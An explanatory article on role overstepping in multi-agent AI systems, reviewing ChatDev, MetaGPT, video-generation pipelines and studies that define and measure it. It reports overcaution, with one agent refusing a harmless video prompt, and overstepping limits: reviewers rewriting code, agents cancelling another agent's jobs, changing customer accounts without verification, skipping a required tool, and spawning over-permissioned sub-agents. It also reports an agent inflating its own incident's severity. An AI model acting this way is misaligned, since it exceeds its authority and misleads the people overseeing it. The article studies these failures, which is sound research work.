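# When specialised models in multi-agent AI systems exceed their roles

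## What is a role in a system made of several models?

Many AI systems run on several models instead of one. A request for a short film may go first to a language model that plans the shots, then to a video model that makes the footage, then to another model that checks the result. Engineers call a system multi-agent when several such parts exchange messages or files to complete a task. Each part's role is the set of responsibilities, inputs, outputs and permissions that the builder assigned to it. In many of these systems, a role includes less than a job title like "reviewer" suggests. Sometimes a part does something outside its role, as when a reviewer rewrites code it was supposed to comment on. Researchers call this role overstepping, and studying how often it happens or what prevents it requires first knowing what the role consists of.

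### Models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A single language model can write computer code, a shot list, a code review or an order to another model, because all of these are text. A vision-language model also accepts images or video frames. A video generation model takes a text description, often with a reference image, and returns a clip. *Plans You Can Check* (2026) distinguishes these generators, which make new footage, from systems that assemble cuts from a library of existing footage.

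A language model can only produce text on its own, but tool calls let it use other software. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments (say, "generate clip", with a prompt and a length), the surrounding program runs the tool, and the output or an error message is added to the model's input. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) describes this cycle for video generation. The controlling model has tools for generating and verifying segments, and a limit of ten steps in training or twenty in evaluation. After each step, it receives the result and chooses the next action. If it tries to finish while a requested segment is missing, the program continues the loop and returns an instruction to generate that segment.

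A model run in a loop like this, with instructions and usually tools, is an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a model plus "software scaffolding", meaning tools, communication protocols and memory. The word "component" covers agents and also parts such as a video generator, which returns a clip on request and takes no further steps. The component that divides a task and hands out the pieces is the orchestrator, and a component whose job is to judge another's work is a verifier.

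### Why builders divide the work

Some systems need more than one model because no single model can produce every kind of output required. A film-making system built around a model that outputs only text, for example, needs a second model to produce the video. How much of the reasoning to leave to that second model is still an open question. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on video editing, finds that the closest earlier systems, which generate images, share the practice of planning outside the generator so that the generator receives more complete instructions.

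Companies often end up with systems of several models for organisational reasons. Reid and colleagues observe that departments automate their own work separately, then discover that the resulting agents depend on each other. For example, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll.

The reason for dividing work into roles is less obvious when every part is a language model, since one model could in principle do the whole job. The argument for dividing it is that a model handles a large task better in small pieces. The two systems that most measurements of overstepping come from both started from that argument.

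### ChatDev and MetaGPT

ChatDev and MetaGPT are simulated software companies that take a short request for a program and are meant to return working code. Both appeared as preprints in 2023 and at research conferences in 2024.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) arranges software development as a chain of conversations that runs through design, coding and testing. In coding, agents write the program and then complete the unfinished parts. Testing includes a code review, done without running the program, and a system test, which runs it. Exactly two agents talk in each subtask: an instructor, who directs the work, and an assistant, who answers with a solution. In the code review, for example, a reviewer instructs and a programmer revises. The two agents continue until they agree. In the experiments, a subtask ended after two revisions that left the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.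 Only the agreed solution goes forward to the next phase, without the conversation that led to it.

ChatDev supports seven roles, which *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. An agent's role may change from one phase to the next. The assistant, which normally takes instructions, may also question the instructor before answering, for example about the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues call this a deliberate "role reversal" and use it to reduce coding errors. They also list unintended "role flipping" among the problems their prompts have to prevent.

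Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, replaced most of the conversation between agents with documents. Their company has five roles that work in a fixed order. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. From this, the architect produces a list of files, data structures and interface definitions, and the project manager breaks the design into tasks. The engineer writes the code, runs it and tries up to three times to repair what fails. A quality-assurance engineer then writes tests. The agents publish their documents to a shared message pool and subscribe to the kinds they need. Each agent starts work only once the documents it depends on have arrived.

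One of the worked examples is a desktop program that reads colours off the screen. The product manager's document compares rival colour pickers and sets the goal of updating the values in real time. The architect chooses the programming libraries and names four files. The engineer writes one of them, a colour picker, as a short piece of Python, and the quality-assurance engineer writes a test that checks whether the starting colour is black. When the engineer's code produces errors, the engineer goes back to the requirements document and the design before trying again.

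Roles improved the programs in two experiments. Hong and colleagues removed roles in a small test and rated the programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). An engineer alone scored 1.0. Adding a product manager, architect and project manager raised the score to 4.0 and cut the number of human corrections from 10 to 2.5. Qian and colleagues kept all the agents and deleted only the role descriptions from their prompts, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. A programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its description mentioned a preference for them, but wrote bare command-line programs without the description. The descriptions improved the output by indicating what good work looks like, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent keeps to its description.

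These results come from the models of 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) compared a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, with stored runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT on 30 programming tasks. Gemini solved 24, including 15 that ChatDev had failed and 13 that MetaGPT had failed. The reverse happened once, with ChatDev. The paper attributes the difference to the newer model's strength, which seems right. But because the teams used weaker models, the comparison doesn't show how the strong model would perform if it were divided into a team.

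### Specialised by training or by instruction

A video generator cannot review code. Given a program and a request for comments, it would return a clip, because training fixed what kind of output it produces. A language model in the role of reviewer has no limit of that sort. Qian and colleagues write the making of a ChatDev agent as a single operation,

$$\mathcal{I} = \rho(\mathrm{LLM}, P_I), \qquad \mathcal{A} = \rho(\mathrm{LLM}, P_A),$$

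where $\mathcal{I}$ is the instructor, $\mathcal{A}$ the assistant, $P_I$ and $P_A$ their system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and $\rho$ the step that attaches a prompt to a model. The same LLM appears on both sides. Take the prompts away and the instructor and the assistant are one and the same model.

Researchers still build teams in which one model fills every role. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with a single small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, in all the roles. They quote a message from a ChatDev reviewer that was instructed to give only high-priority comments and suggestions. The reviewer correctly notes that the program has no function for displaying cultural facts, which was the program's purpose, and suggests what to add. It then announces an updated version and writes the code.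 It had the programmer's abilities because both roles used the same model.

Using a different model for each role does not prevent a model from doing another role's work. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, tested teams of up to twelve agents drawn from at least five model families, with separate families for planning, retrieval, verification and other roles. These agents differ in skill and style, but they all write text, so a verifier from one family can produce a plan as readily as a planner from another.

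Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, falls somewhere in between. The agent in *Aurora* is a vision-language model fine-tuned to write edit plans, and it works alongside a separately trained video model. Fine-tuning presumably makes the agent much more likely to produce edit plans than anything else, but it can still produce other output, unlike a video generator, which can produce only video.

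### Three places to fix a role

A builder can fix a role in the written description, in the interface and in the permissions. Most systems use some mixture.

Part of a role is its written description. In MetaGPT, this gives an agent's name, profile, goal and constraints. ChatDev's system prompts cover the aim of the subtask, the role, the available tools, the rules of the conversation and when to stop. Job titles are a poor guide to an agent's duties. In *CodeAgent* (2024), a code-review system, the reviewer's description includes "fixing bugs", so the reviewer would be doing its job by making the kind of fixes that took the ChatDev reviewer outside its role.

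Role descriptions also have gaps. In a ChatDev log reproduced in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, the prompt for the chief technology officer covers high-level decisions about technology infrastructure and working alongside other staff, and ends with an instruction to write a response that solves the requested instruction. It does not rule out writing the program. Maliha and colleagues propose a stricter contract for each role that lists required and prohibited behaviours. Even a complete description is still text in a prompt. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such limits "soft" and write that they weaken over long exchanges because a model can take only so much text into account.

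A component's interface is what it receives and returns. ChatDev's agents exchange free conversation, MetaGPT's exchange documents in set formats, and some video systems define the exchange more strictly. In *MVAgent* (2026), a screenwriter agent supplies the shot plan and lasting elements such as characters, other agents supply a view of the setting and a record of what has changed between shots, and the orchestrator combines these typed inputs into a single request to the generator. A narrow interface rules out many kinds of output. For example, a critic cannot deliver a rewritten script if the software accepts only a number from 1 to 10 from it. A free-text field allows almost any output. Maliha and colleagues make the same point about workflows like MetaGPT's, where the agents may speak in the right order but one of them can still produce a message that belongs to another role.

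Permissions are the tools a component can call and the files or systems it can read and alter. MetaGPT's product manager can search the web and its engineer can run code. Unlike a description, a permission can still apply regardless of what the model writes, as long as software outside the model enforces it. For example, a reviewer without write access to the code folder can still paste a new program into its comments, but it cannot replace the original file.

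A prompt-only role exists only in a model's instructions. In an enforced role, software outside the model imposes the limits, through file permissions or a restricted set of tools. A single component can have both kinds of role, with some duties only written in its instructions and others enforced by software.

### A video pipeline as an example

The running example is an imaginary video pipeline with a planner, a video generator, a critic and an editor. A user has asked it for a thirty-second film of a lighthouse in a storm.

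The parts of the lighthouse pipeline come from published systems. In *VISTA* (2025), a multimodal language model splits the user's request into timed scenes, a generator makes candidate videos, critics judge them, and the system refines the prompt and tries again. The separate editor follows EditDuet, which *Auto-Director* (2026) describes as an editor working on existing clips with a critic that comments in ordinary language. Systems divide these roles differently. *InterleaveThinker* (2026) makes sequences of images and text, and its critic both scores each image and improves the prompt for the next attempt. In the lighthouse pipeline, only the planner rewrites prompts.

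| Component | Receives | Returns | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (language model) | The user's request; the critic's reports | A shot list and a text prompt for each shot | The shot list and the prompts |
| Video generator | One prompt, sometimes with a reference image | One clip | Nothing |
| Critic (vision-language model) | One clip and the description of its shot | A score and a list of faults | Its own report |
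| Editor (language model with editing tools) | The accepted clips and the shot list | The finished film | The order and length of clips on the timeline |

The planner is also the orchestrator. It sends each prompt to the generator, reads the critic's report, and then either accepts the clip or requests another. The critic is the verifier. The generator is a component but not an agent, and training alone limits it to its task. Instructions specialise the other three models, though each of them could write a shot list, a critique or a computer program.

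Suppose the builder has given the planner a tool for running code so that it can check the length and format of each clip. The generator twice returns the storm shot with a lighthouse that bends in the wind. The planner could revise the prompt. It could also write a short program that draws a lighthouse and some slanting lines for rain, save the result as a video file, and pass that to the editor. The description assigns making footage to the generator, but it may not forbid the planner to make any. The editor's interface accepts any video file. The planner has permission to run code and, because nobody thought to prevent it, to save files in the folder where the clips go.

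## When does a component overstep its role?

If the planner in the lighthouse pipeline draws its own lighthouse, it produces footage, which is the video generator's job. Whether that counts as overstepping depends partly on what the builder wrote about the planner's role. It also depends on the definition of overstepping, since researchers have proposed several that lead to different answers in some ordinary cases.

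### Work that another role's instruction covers

Yang and colleagues define overstepping for a system with roles $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Each role $r_i$ has an instruction $I_{r_i}$, which sets out its responsibilities and limits. Given the context of a subtask, $x_i$, the agent in that role produces a trajectory, the record of its messages and actions:

$$\tau_i = \mathrm{LLM}(x_i, I_{r_i}).$$

A role oversteps if its trajectory $\tau_i$ contains behaviour that falls within another role's responsibilities, as described in that role's instruction $I_{r_j}$. For example, ChatDev makes the programmer responsible for revising the code, so a reviewer oversteps if its trajectory contains a revised program.

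The formula doesn't define where overstepping begins. Yang and colleagues defined this in their prompt for GPT-4o, the language model that judged the trajectories. An agent may discuss or evaluate another role's work and suggest what that role should do next. It oversteps only when it does that role's work itself, regardless of quality. One clear instance is enough, so a reviewer that makes ten useful comments and then writes one function gets the same label as a reviewer that rewrites the whole program.

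In the ChatDev review of the cultural-facts program, the reviewer wrote the missing code. In a second version, used for comparison, the reviewer only says that the programmer should add a source of facts and a way to show them. The advice is nearly the same, but the reviewer oversteps only in the first version, by writing the code.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category. It reviews 55 studies and sorts the failures of agent systems into 36 types, including "role violation". An agent commits a role violation by taking on responsibilities meant for others or by "failing to act within its assigned boundaries". The category also covers omissions, as one of the paper's examples shows. A navigator agent works out a solution but never passes it to the planner, which then takes unrelated actions. The navigator left part of its own job undone but did not do anyone else's,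 so it did not overstep under the definition of Yang and colleagues.

Omissions are best kept separate from overstepping because they need different remedies. Removing an agent's access to a folder can stop it from doing too much there, but it can't make an agent speak up when it should. The two often occur together. For example, a planner that draws its own lighthouse has usually also failed to send the generator a better prompt.

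### What the narrow definition misses

Yang and colleagues compare an agent's behaviour with the instructions of the other roles, so they can't catch work that falls outside every role. If the lighthouse planner also composed a soundtrack, for example, it would exceed its role, but the comparison would miss this because no other component makes music. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints that users of AI agents posted on Reddit and put this kind of behaviour in a category called "unsanctioned scope expansion", separate from "role boundary violation", where an agent acts outside the role it was given. Their collection of 6,623 failures included 498 cases of scope expansion and 52 role boundary violations, although we can't tell from Reddit posts how common either one is.

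Instructions from one component to another are also easy to miss, because an order and a suggestion may use the same words and the judge's prompt allows suggestions. Whether "use a stone tower in the next clip" is an order depends on who receives it and what the recipient does with such messages.

The definition has a third gap when two agents have the same kind of role over different things. If two agents each manage one software release, cancelling jobs is a normal part of both roles. An agent that cancels the other's job is doing a kind of work its own instruction covers, but on something that belongs to the other agent.

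Maliha and colleagues close much of this gap with the contract they propose for each role. They turn each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does, and they represent a role as a subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few basic functions. The score for a message from agent $i$ at turn $t$ has four parts:

$$E_{i,t} = \alpha D^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + \beta D^{\text{leak}}_{i,t} + \gamma D^{\text{ling}}_{i,t} + \delta D^{\text{logic}}_{i,t}.$$

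$D^{\text{out}}$ measures how much of the agent's behaviour lies outside its own role, whether or not it belongs to another role, so the soundtrack would raise it. $D^{\text{leak}}$ measures how much lies inside the other roles, which is close to what Yang and colleagues look for. $D^{\text{ling}}$ rises when a message performs a conversational act that the role doesn't allow, such as delegating. $D^{\text{logic}}$ counts prohibited behaviours that occur and required behaviours that don't, so it includes omissions. The weights $\alpha$ to $\delta$ set how much each part matters.

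In a pilot analysis, $D^{\text{out}}$ and $D^{\text{leak}}$ correlated at 0.76. Maliha and colleagues conclude that agents leaving their own role often move towards another agent's role. If so, the narrow definition would include a good share of cases. Some of the correlation may come from the method, though, since both scores measure the same vector and the other roles may cover much of the space outside any one role.

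### Takeover, unassigned direction and permission breach

Broadly, a component oversteps its role when it does anything that its role does not include, as in the soundtrack example. Most of the cases that matter in a team take one of three more specific forms, and a single act can take more than one.

A takeover happens when a component does work, or makes a decision, that the builder assigned to another component. The ChatDev reviewer takes over work when it writes a new version of the program. In an example from Maliha and colleagues, an executor, the agent that carries out actions, makes a change that another agent should have approved first. Making changes is the executor's job, so it has taken over only the decision to approve this one.

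A component gives unassigned direction when it sends another component instructions, code or settings without having that responsibility. In the lighthouse pipeline, the critic reports faults to the planner, and only the planner writes prompts. A critic that recommends a stone tower in its report is making a suggestion, but one that sends the generator a new prompt asking for a stone tower is directing the generator, and the planner may not know that the prompt has changed. Builders can also assign this kind of authority on purpose. ChatDev's assistant, for example, is designed to question its instructor. Mittal and colleagues found a related complaint among users, that agents started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them more permissions than the user had authorised.

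A component commits a permission breach when it uses data, tools or systems that it was not authorised to use. A component may be able to do something without being authorised to do it, and *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses this difference to define a violation. Let $P$ be the set of actions the software permits and $D \subseteq P$ the set that the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is an action in $P \setminus D$ (permitted but not assigned) that changes the state of something.

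In one of Kanchi's test environments, two agents each prepare a software release on a shared system. A written record assigns each agent one sequence of automated jobs, but their accounts can cancel any job in the project. If one agent cancels the other's job, the software accepts the command as an ordinary one and the other's release fails. Kanchi compares this to an engineer who has access to a company's live systems and restarts another team's service without being asked, which the engineer should not do even though the access allows it. Kanchi also argues that this gap between access and assignment is normal, because organisations grant permissions to whole job categories and rarely change them, while the work that each agent should be doing can change by the hour.

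A permission breach covers somewhat more than $P \setminus D$. It also includes reading confidential files without altering them, which changes no state, and getting round a technical barrier, which falls outside $P$. Neither is a violation in Kanchi's sense, but in both cases the agent uses something it had no authority to use.

### The same animation in three designs

In each of the designs below, the lighthouse planner draws the storm shot in code after the generator has failed twice. The code, the video file and the finished film are the same each time, and only the builder's instructions differ.

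Suppose the builder told the planner to write animation code for any shot that can be drawn simply, and to send the rest to the video generator. Writing code is then part of the planner's role, so the planner hasn't overstepped by doing it. Showing a storm as a few slanting lines may be a poor choice, but the planner was assigned to choose between the two methods.

Now suppose the builder told the planner to send every shot to the video generator. Writing the animation is then a takeover, even after two bad clips, because the planner could have revised the prompt again or reported that the generator couldn't produce the shot. Saving the file is also a permission breach, since the builder meant the code tool only for checking clips. It fits Kanchi's definition: the software permits the action, the instructions don't assign it, and the contents of the folder change.

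The case is harder to judge when the planner's instructions cover writing a shot list and prompts and delivering a finished film, but not who may make the footage. Under the definition of Yang and colleagues, the next place to look is the generator's instruction, but a video generator usually has none and is limited only by its training. The answer therefore depends on whether the builder assigned the footage elsewhere. If a description of the whole system assigns all the clips to the generator, the planner's animation is a takeover, even if the planner never saw that description. If the builder only listed the generator among the tools the planner can call, nobody reserved the footage for the generator, and drawing the shot was one available way to deliver the film. The user might still hate the result, but the builder's complaint would be about a gap in the instructions.

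An evaluator needs the record of who was assigned what to tell these designs apart, because neither the film nor the planner's code shows the difference. Kanchi determines ownership from such a written record, never from the name of a file or job. This works well for jobs and files, which have one owner each. It is harder to apply to work such as "making footage", where the boundary depends on how someone worded a description.

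### A reviewer that fixes an obvious bug

A reviewer's instructions are to comment only. It notices that the programmer has misspelt a variable name, which makes the program crash. It corrects the spelling and returns the program.

The correction is still a takeover, even though it is right and may help the builder. Whether teams work better with this kind of latitude is a separate question. Maliha and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can produce a factually correct output without the authority to do so. If correct work could never be overstepping, no one could judge whether an agent had overstepped until someone had tested the result, and an agent that took over a job would count as keeping to its role whenever it did the job well. CodeAgent's reviewer would not be overstepping if it made the same correction, because its duties include fixing bugs.

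What I have called a correction can reach the programmer in several ways, and this is where the definitions come apart.

A comment that says which name to change is a suggestion, while writing a complete corrected program is the programmer's work. A comment that quotes the one corrected line falls between the two, and the judge's prompt doesn't specify how to classify it. A sensible test is whether the programmer still has to make the change. Kanchi's definition instead requires a change of state, so a one-letter edit to the file would count as overstepping, but a whole program pasted into a comment would not, because it changes nothing in the code folder. Yang and colleagues do count the pasted program. That seems the better rule for ChatDev, since its agents revise the program through conversation and a version written in a message can go forward as the agreed solution.

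### A model that does its own arithmetic

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports 11 instances in which a customer-service agent did arithmetic in its reply although its instructions required it to use a calculator tool. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

The study checked whether agents follow the procedures in their instructions as well as whether they finish the task. It used 424 trajectories from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, all now old models. Whether a run passes the benchmark depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent finally told the customer. Sharma and colleagues added a program called AgentPex, in which a language model first extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions,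 and predicts the steps the task should take. Further calls to the same model then compare the trajectory with those rules and steps.

Claude broke at least one procedure in 48 of the 58 trajectories that had a perfect result on the benchmark. In one of these, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two but never rechecked the bookings to confirm the cancellations. It also told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense, which broke a rule against subjective comments.

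The figure of 48 out of 58 is not a rate of overstepping. By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, with 449 instances in Claude's trajectories. Both actions were part of the agent's role, and the rule only prohibited doing them together. Mittal and colleagues likewise distinguish "instruction violation" from "role boundary violation". Some rarer violations do look like overstepping. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, so it acted before it had the authority to.

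Whether the model oversteps its role in the calculator case depends on whether the instruction was mandatory or advisory. Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should separate commands an agent must obey from advisory instructions, and they propose structured policies that mark the difference. If the calculator is mandatory, the builder has taken arithmetic out of the model's role, and doing the sum oversteps that role even when the answer is right. The model can use its judgement about an easy sum if the calculator is only advisory. "Use the calculator for totals" and "use the video generator for footage" could each be mandatory or advisory, so a builder who wants the lighthouse planner never to draw its own clips should say so.

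The rule requiring the agent to use the calculator makes the case closely resemble a takeover, but the narrow definition would miss it because a calculator is a tool with no role instruction of its own. The trajectories show that the agent skipped the tool, but they can't establish that this was "willful", as the title has it. Sharma and colleagues suggest only that the agent may have treated the call as unnecessary and saved some time or text.

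### Poor work, misreadings and drift

A generator that returns a bending lighthouse has done its own job badly. Mittal and colleagues exclude such failures from their collection, for example when an agent can't solve a coding problem. A travel planner that chose accommodation with a three-night minimum for a two-night trip also did its own job badly, and *SHIELDA* has a separate category for badly structured plans like this one.

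Work within a role can also harm another component. In Kanchi's other test environment, two agents each handle one security incident and compete for limited space in the queue for urgent attention. An agent can push the other's incident back by lowering that incident's severity rating, which breaches its permissions. It can also do this by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Rating that incident is its job, so the exaggeration is dishonest work within its role, and a definition of overstepping should not include it just because the harm is the same.

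An agent can misread its task without overstepping its role. *SHIELDA* describes users of a music tutor who say "this is too slow" and may mean the playback or the pace of the lessons. If the tutor guesses wrong, it is still acting as a tutor. But a misreading can cause overstepping if an agent misunderstands its own role and starts on someone else's work. The definitions count that as overstepping because they concern what the agent did, whatever the reason. Kanchi's detector does not infer intent.

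The literature uses the word "drift" loosely. Maliha and colleagues call a breach in a single message "role drift", so by their definition an agent can drift in its first message. Sharma and colleagues use "drifting" in the everyday sense of change over time, for agents that follow instructions early and depart from them later. The everyday sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a single breach from a trend. For example, a planner that draws the first shot itself, against its instructions, has overstepped without drifting. If a planner's prompts get longer with every shot, it has drifted, though it may never overstep.

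Maliha and colleagues also define a cumulative drift, which adds up an agent's scores over $T$ turns:

$$\mathcal{D}_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho^{\,T-t} E_{i,t}, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1.$$

A value of $\rho$ below 1 gives recent turns more weight. The sum can grow even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. In the pilot, turns that kept to the role scored 0.36 on average. With $\rho = 1$, an agent that scored 0.36 on every turn would reach 3.6 after ten turns and 7.2 after twenty. To find out whether an agent drifts in the everyday sense, one has to compare its later turns with its earlier ones.

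## What happens when a language model directs an image or video model?

The lighthouse planner can produce a storm shot in three ways. It can write a text prompt, perhaps with a plan of where each object should go, for the surrounding software to pass to the video generator. It can write code that calls the generator and also controls how many clips to request and what happens to them. Or it can write code that describes the shapes and movements in the shot, which a program called a renderer turns into video frames without using a generator.

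Builders assign language models all three kinds of work, so none is overstepping in itself. A tool call is the smallest example of code that calls a generator, but a free script gives the planner far more control. The planner can request twenty clips, keep one and crop it, or save a file the generator didn't make. It uses the same code tool whether its script calls the generator or draws a lighthouse itself, so a builder who permits one has usually permitted the other.

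### Planning a layout for a video generator

In *GENMAC*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models to direct a video generator on requests that generators often get wrong, such as scenes with several objects that each have their own colour or movement. In their system, GenMAC, a design agent first turns the user's prompt into a layout that lists the objects in each frame and gives each one a box marking its size and position. An existing video model (VideoCrafter2 or HunyuanVideo) then makes the clip.

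The layout acts on the generator while it works. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. At each step $t$, it computes an attention map $A_t^o$ for each object $o$, which shows how strongly each region of the frame responds to that object's name. GenMAC compares this map with a mask $M_t^o$ that equals 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside it:

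$$L_o = -\beta\,\mathrm{Topk}(A_t^o \odot M_t^o) + \mathrm{Topk}\big(A_t^o \odot (1 - M_t^o)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Topk}$ averages the highest values, and $\beta$, the guidance scale, sets how much attention inside the box counts. $L_o$ falls as attention moves into the box. GenMAC adds up $L_o$ over the objects to get $L$ and adjusts the unfinished video $z_t$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$z'_t = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} L,$$

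where $\alpha_t$ is the size of the adjustment. Each adjustment pushes the object towards its box. If the language model put the box in the wrong place, the same calculation pushes the object there, because nothing in the formula compares the box with the user's request.

That comparison happens after the clip is finished. Four agents, all running on GPT-4o, look at the clip in a fixed order and prepare the next attempt.

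| Agent | Receives, besides the clip | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The user's prompt | A list of mismatches, or a signal to stop |
| Suggestion | The list of mismatches | A proposed fix and a choice of correction agent |
| Correction | The proposed fix and the previous design | New boxes, guidance scale or prompt, in ordinary language |
| Output structuring | The correction | The same changes in a fixed data format |

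Between attempts, the agents can change the prompt, the boxes and $\beta$, but not the video model. One correction agent handles things that should stay constant, a second handles changes over time and a third handles movement. The loop ends when the verification agent accepts the clip or the system reaches its maximum number of attempts.

One of the test prompts was "Rabbit police officer directs traffic." When a single agent had to do the whole redesign, it replied that it couldn't assist. Without a suggestion agent between them, a verification agent and a correction agent proposed the same correction every time until they ran out of attempts. The full team succeeded on its second attempt by adding boxes for two toy cars and rewriting the prompt to mention them. The user had asked for traffic, but a language model chose the toy cars. No agent overstepped in doing this, because rewriting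 the prompt was the team's job.

Huang and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on T2V-CompBench, a benchmark that scores videos in seven categories. VideoCrafter2 averaged 0.468 alone and 0.550 with a layout from the design agent. The score rose only to 0.551 when a single agent redesigned the video several times, while the full team reached 0.602. Most of the team's advantage came from the suggestion agent. The team scored 0.548 without the suggestion and output structuring agents, and 0.597 when the suggestion agent was added back. Replacing the three specialised correction agents with one general agent gave 0.580.

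These results support dividing the work, but the full team makes four model calls per attempt compared with the single agent's one, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might manage the redesign alone.

### Why the generator cannot push back

ChatDev's assistant can question its instructor before it answers, but a video generator cannot point out that a box is in the wrong place or that the user asked for one flower instead of two. In GenMAC's later attempts, the generator may not even receive the user's original words. A mistake by the language model therefore ends up in the video unless another component detects it.

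Generators sometimes fail to follow instructions. When a prompt described a giant cat wearing VR glasses, for example, VideoCrafter2 left out the glasses. Such failures must occasionally keep a mistaken instruction out of a video, but only by chance, and a generator that follows prompts more closely will also reproduce more of their mistakes.

Software around a generator can refuse a request even though the generator can't. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this for DALL·E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the system on 500 prompts, taken from an early trial, that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image side of the system stopped another 29.0%. The safeguards on the image side include a classifier that checks finished images for prohibited content. It doesn't check whether the picture matches the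 user's request, so an unrequested but harmless toy car would pass.

### Sending work back

A builder can compensate for the generator's lack of feedback by letting later agents return work to earlier ones. *Hollywood Town* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in OmniAgent, which turns a one-sentence prompt into a film of about a minute. Its agents follow the stages of film production, from script and storyboard to editing. GPT-4o does their reasoning and writes their messages, and separate models make the images, video and sound. Each agent can use only the models its function requires.

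Each agent in OmniAgent returns a piece of work, such as a script or a clip, and instructions for the agents after it, so directing later stages is part of its assigned role. Agents can also send directions to earlier stages. For example, if the script supervisor finds that a shot contradicts the script, it can ask the scriptwriter for a revision. The software closes each backward connection after it has carried three messages, but doesn't limit forward messages.

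Wei and colleagues illustrate these backward steps with a video generator that reports a continuity problem to the scriptwriter. In OmniAgent, however, GPT-4o writes the agents' messages, so the report would come from a language model directing the generator.

The three-message limit prevents endless revision, but it doesn't control what an agent may ask for. A script supervisor could use its messages to report three contradictions or to dictate three new scenes. Any contradiction that remains when the connection closes ends up in the film.

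Twelve ordinary viewers and four film experts rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. A version in which one director agent gave work to all the others scored 2.77 for overall experience. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy raised this to 2.85, and the full system scored 3.02. These differences are small for 16 raters and three prompts, with standard deviations of 0.50 to 0.65. The full system added both the backward steps and group discussions, which an agent can call when it lacks information, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Wei and colleagues leave tests of different retry limits to future work.

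### Making video from code alone

When a language model writes code for a renderer, it decides everything that appears on the screen. *Kubrick* (He, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built on Blender, a 3D graphics program that can run Python scripts. A director agent divides the user's description into scene, characters, motion, lighting and camera work, and fills in missing details. A programmer agent writes a script for each part, using a library of functions, and Blender renders it. A reviewer agent then examines screenshots and the coordinates where each movement starts and ends, and either passes the result or rejects it with suggestions. The programmer revises the script, or adds a new function if the library can't do what the reviewer asked. Each part gets up to 15 rounds of review.

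Only the programmer can change the scripts and the library. The reviewer gives comments, and the director's plan stays fixed once reviewing starts. He et al. tried including the director in the review loop but left it out because its plans barely changed. They also tried splitting the programmer into specialists, such as a camera operator and a scene designer, and saw no clear improvement.

In Kubrick's main numerical ablation, letting the agents look up Blender's documentation and the subtitles of video tutorials cut the average number of review and library-update rounds from 20.25 to 11.90. This tested the effect of added knowledge, not of the agents' roles. In a study with 30 users, Kubrick's videos scored 3.93 out of 5 overall, against 3.35 for the best of seven video generators. That result supports using Blender for scenes with large movements, but it doesn't show how much the three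 roles contributed.

Neither a renderer nor a generator can check whether its instructions make sense. A renderer does reject code that won't run, and it returns an error message that an agent can use. But if a script runs and wrongly puts the lighthouse in the sea, the renderer will draw it there, and the reviewer has to catch the mistake. Kubrick's reviewer sometimes misjudged which way a character was facing or what it was doing. A misplaced lighthouse is easier to trace in a script, where a line of code sets its position, than in a generator, which has no such line.

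*Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) uses this in a system that makes teaching videos. A planner outlines the lesson and writes a storyboard that pairs each line of the lecture with an animation. A coder turns each section into a program for Manim, a Python library for mathematical animation. If the program fails, the coder first tries to repair the faulty line and its neighbours, then tries the surrounding block, and finally rewrites the whole section. A critic, a vision-language model, examines the rendered section alongside its code.

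The critic needs help with positions because such models can often detect that something is misplaced but can't specify where it should go. Code2Video divides the screen into a grid of 36 cells and keeps a table of the cells each object occupies and the lines of code that put it there. If a label covers part of a diagram, the critic can find the relevant line and a free cell for the label. Chen and colleagues make the revised code part of the critic's stage, so a critic that returns new code stays within its role, whereas a ChatDev reviewer that does so exceeds its role.

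Chen and colleagues measured how much the videos teach. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as if it had no knowledge of a topic, then scored how much its quiz results improved after it was shown the video. With GPT-4.1 writing the videos, the full system scored 82.0. The score fell to 60.7 without the critic and to 40.5 without the planner, close to the 37.0 GPT-4.1 scored when it wrote the code alone. The planner seems to matter most, though the test depends on how well a model can act as if it lacks knowledge it has.

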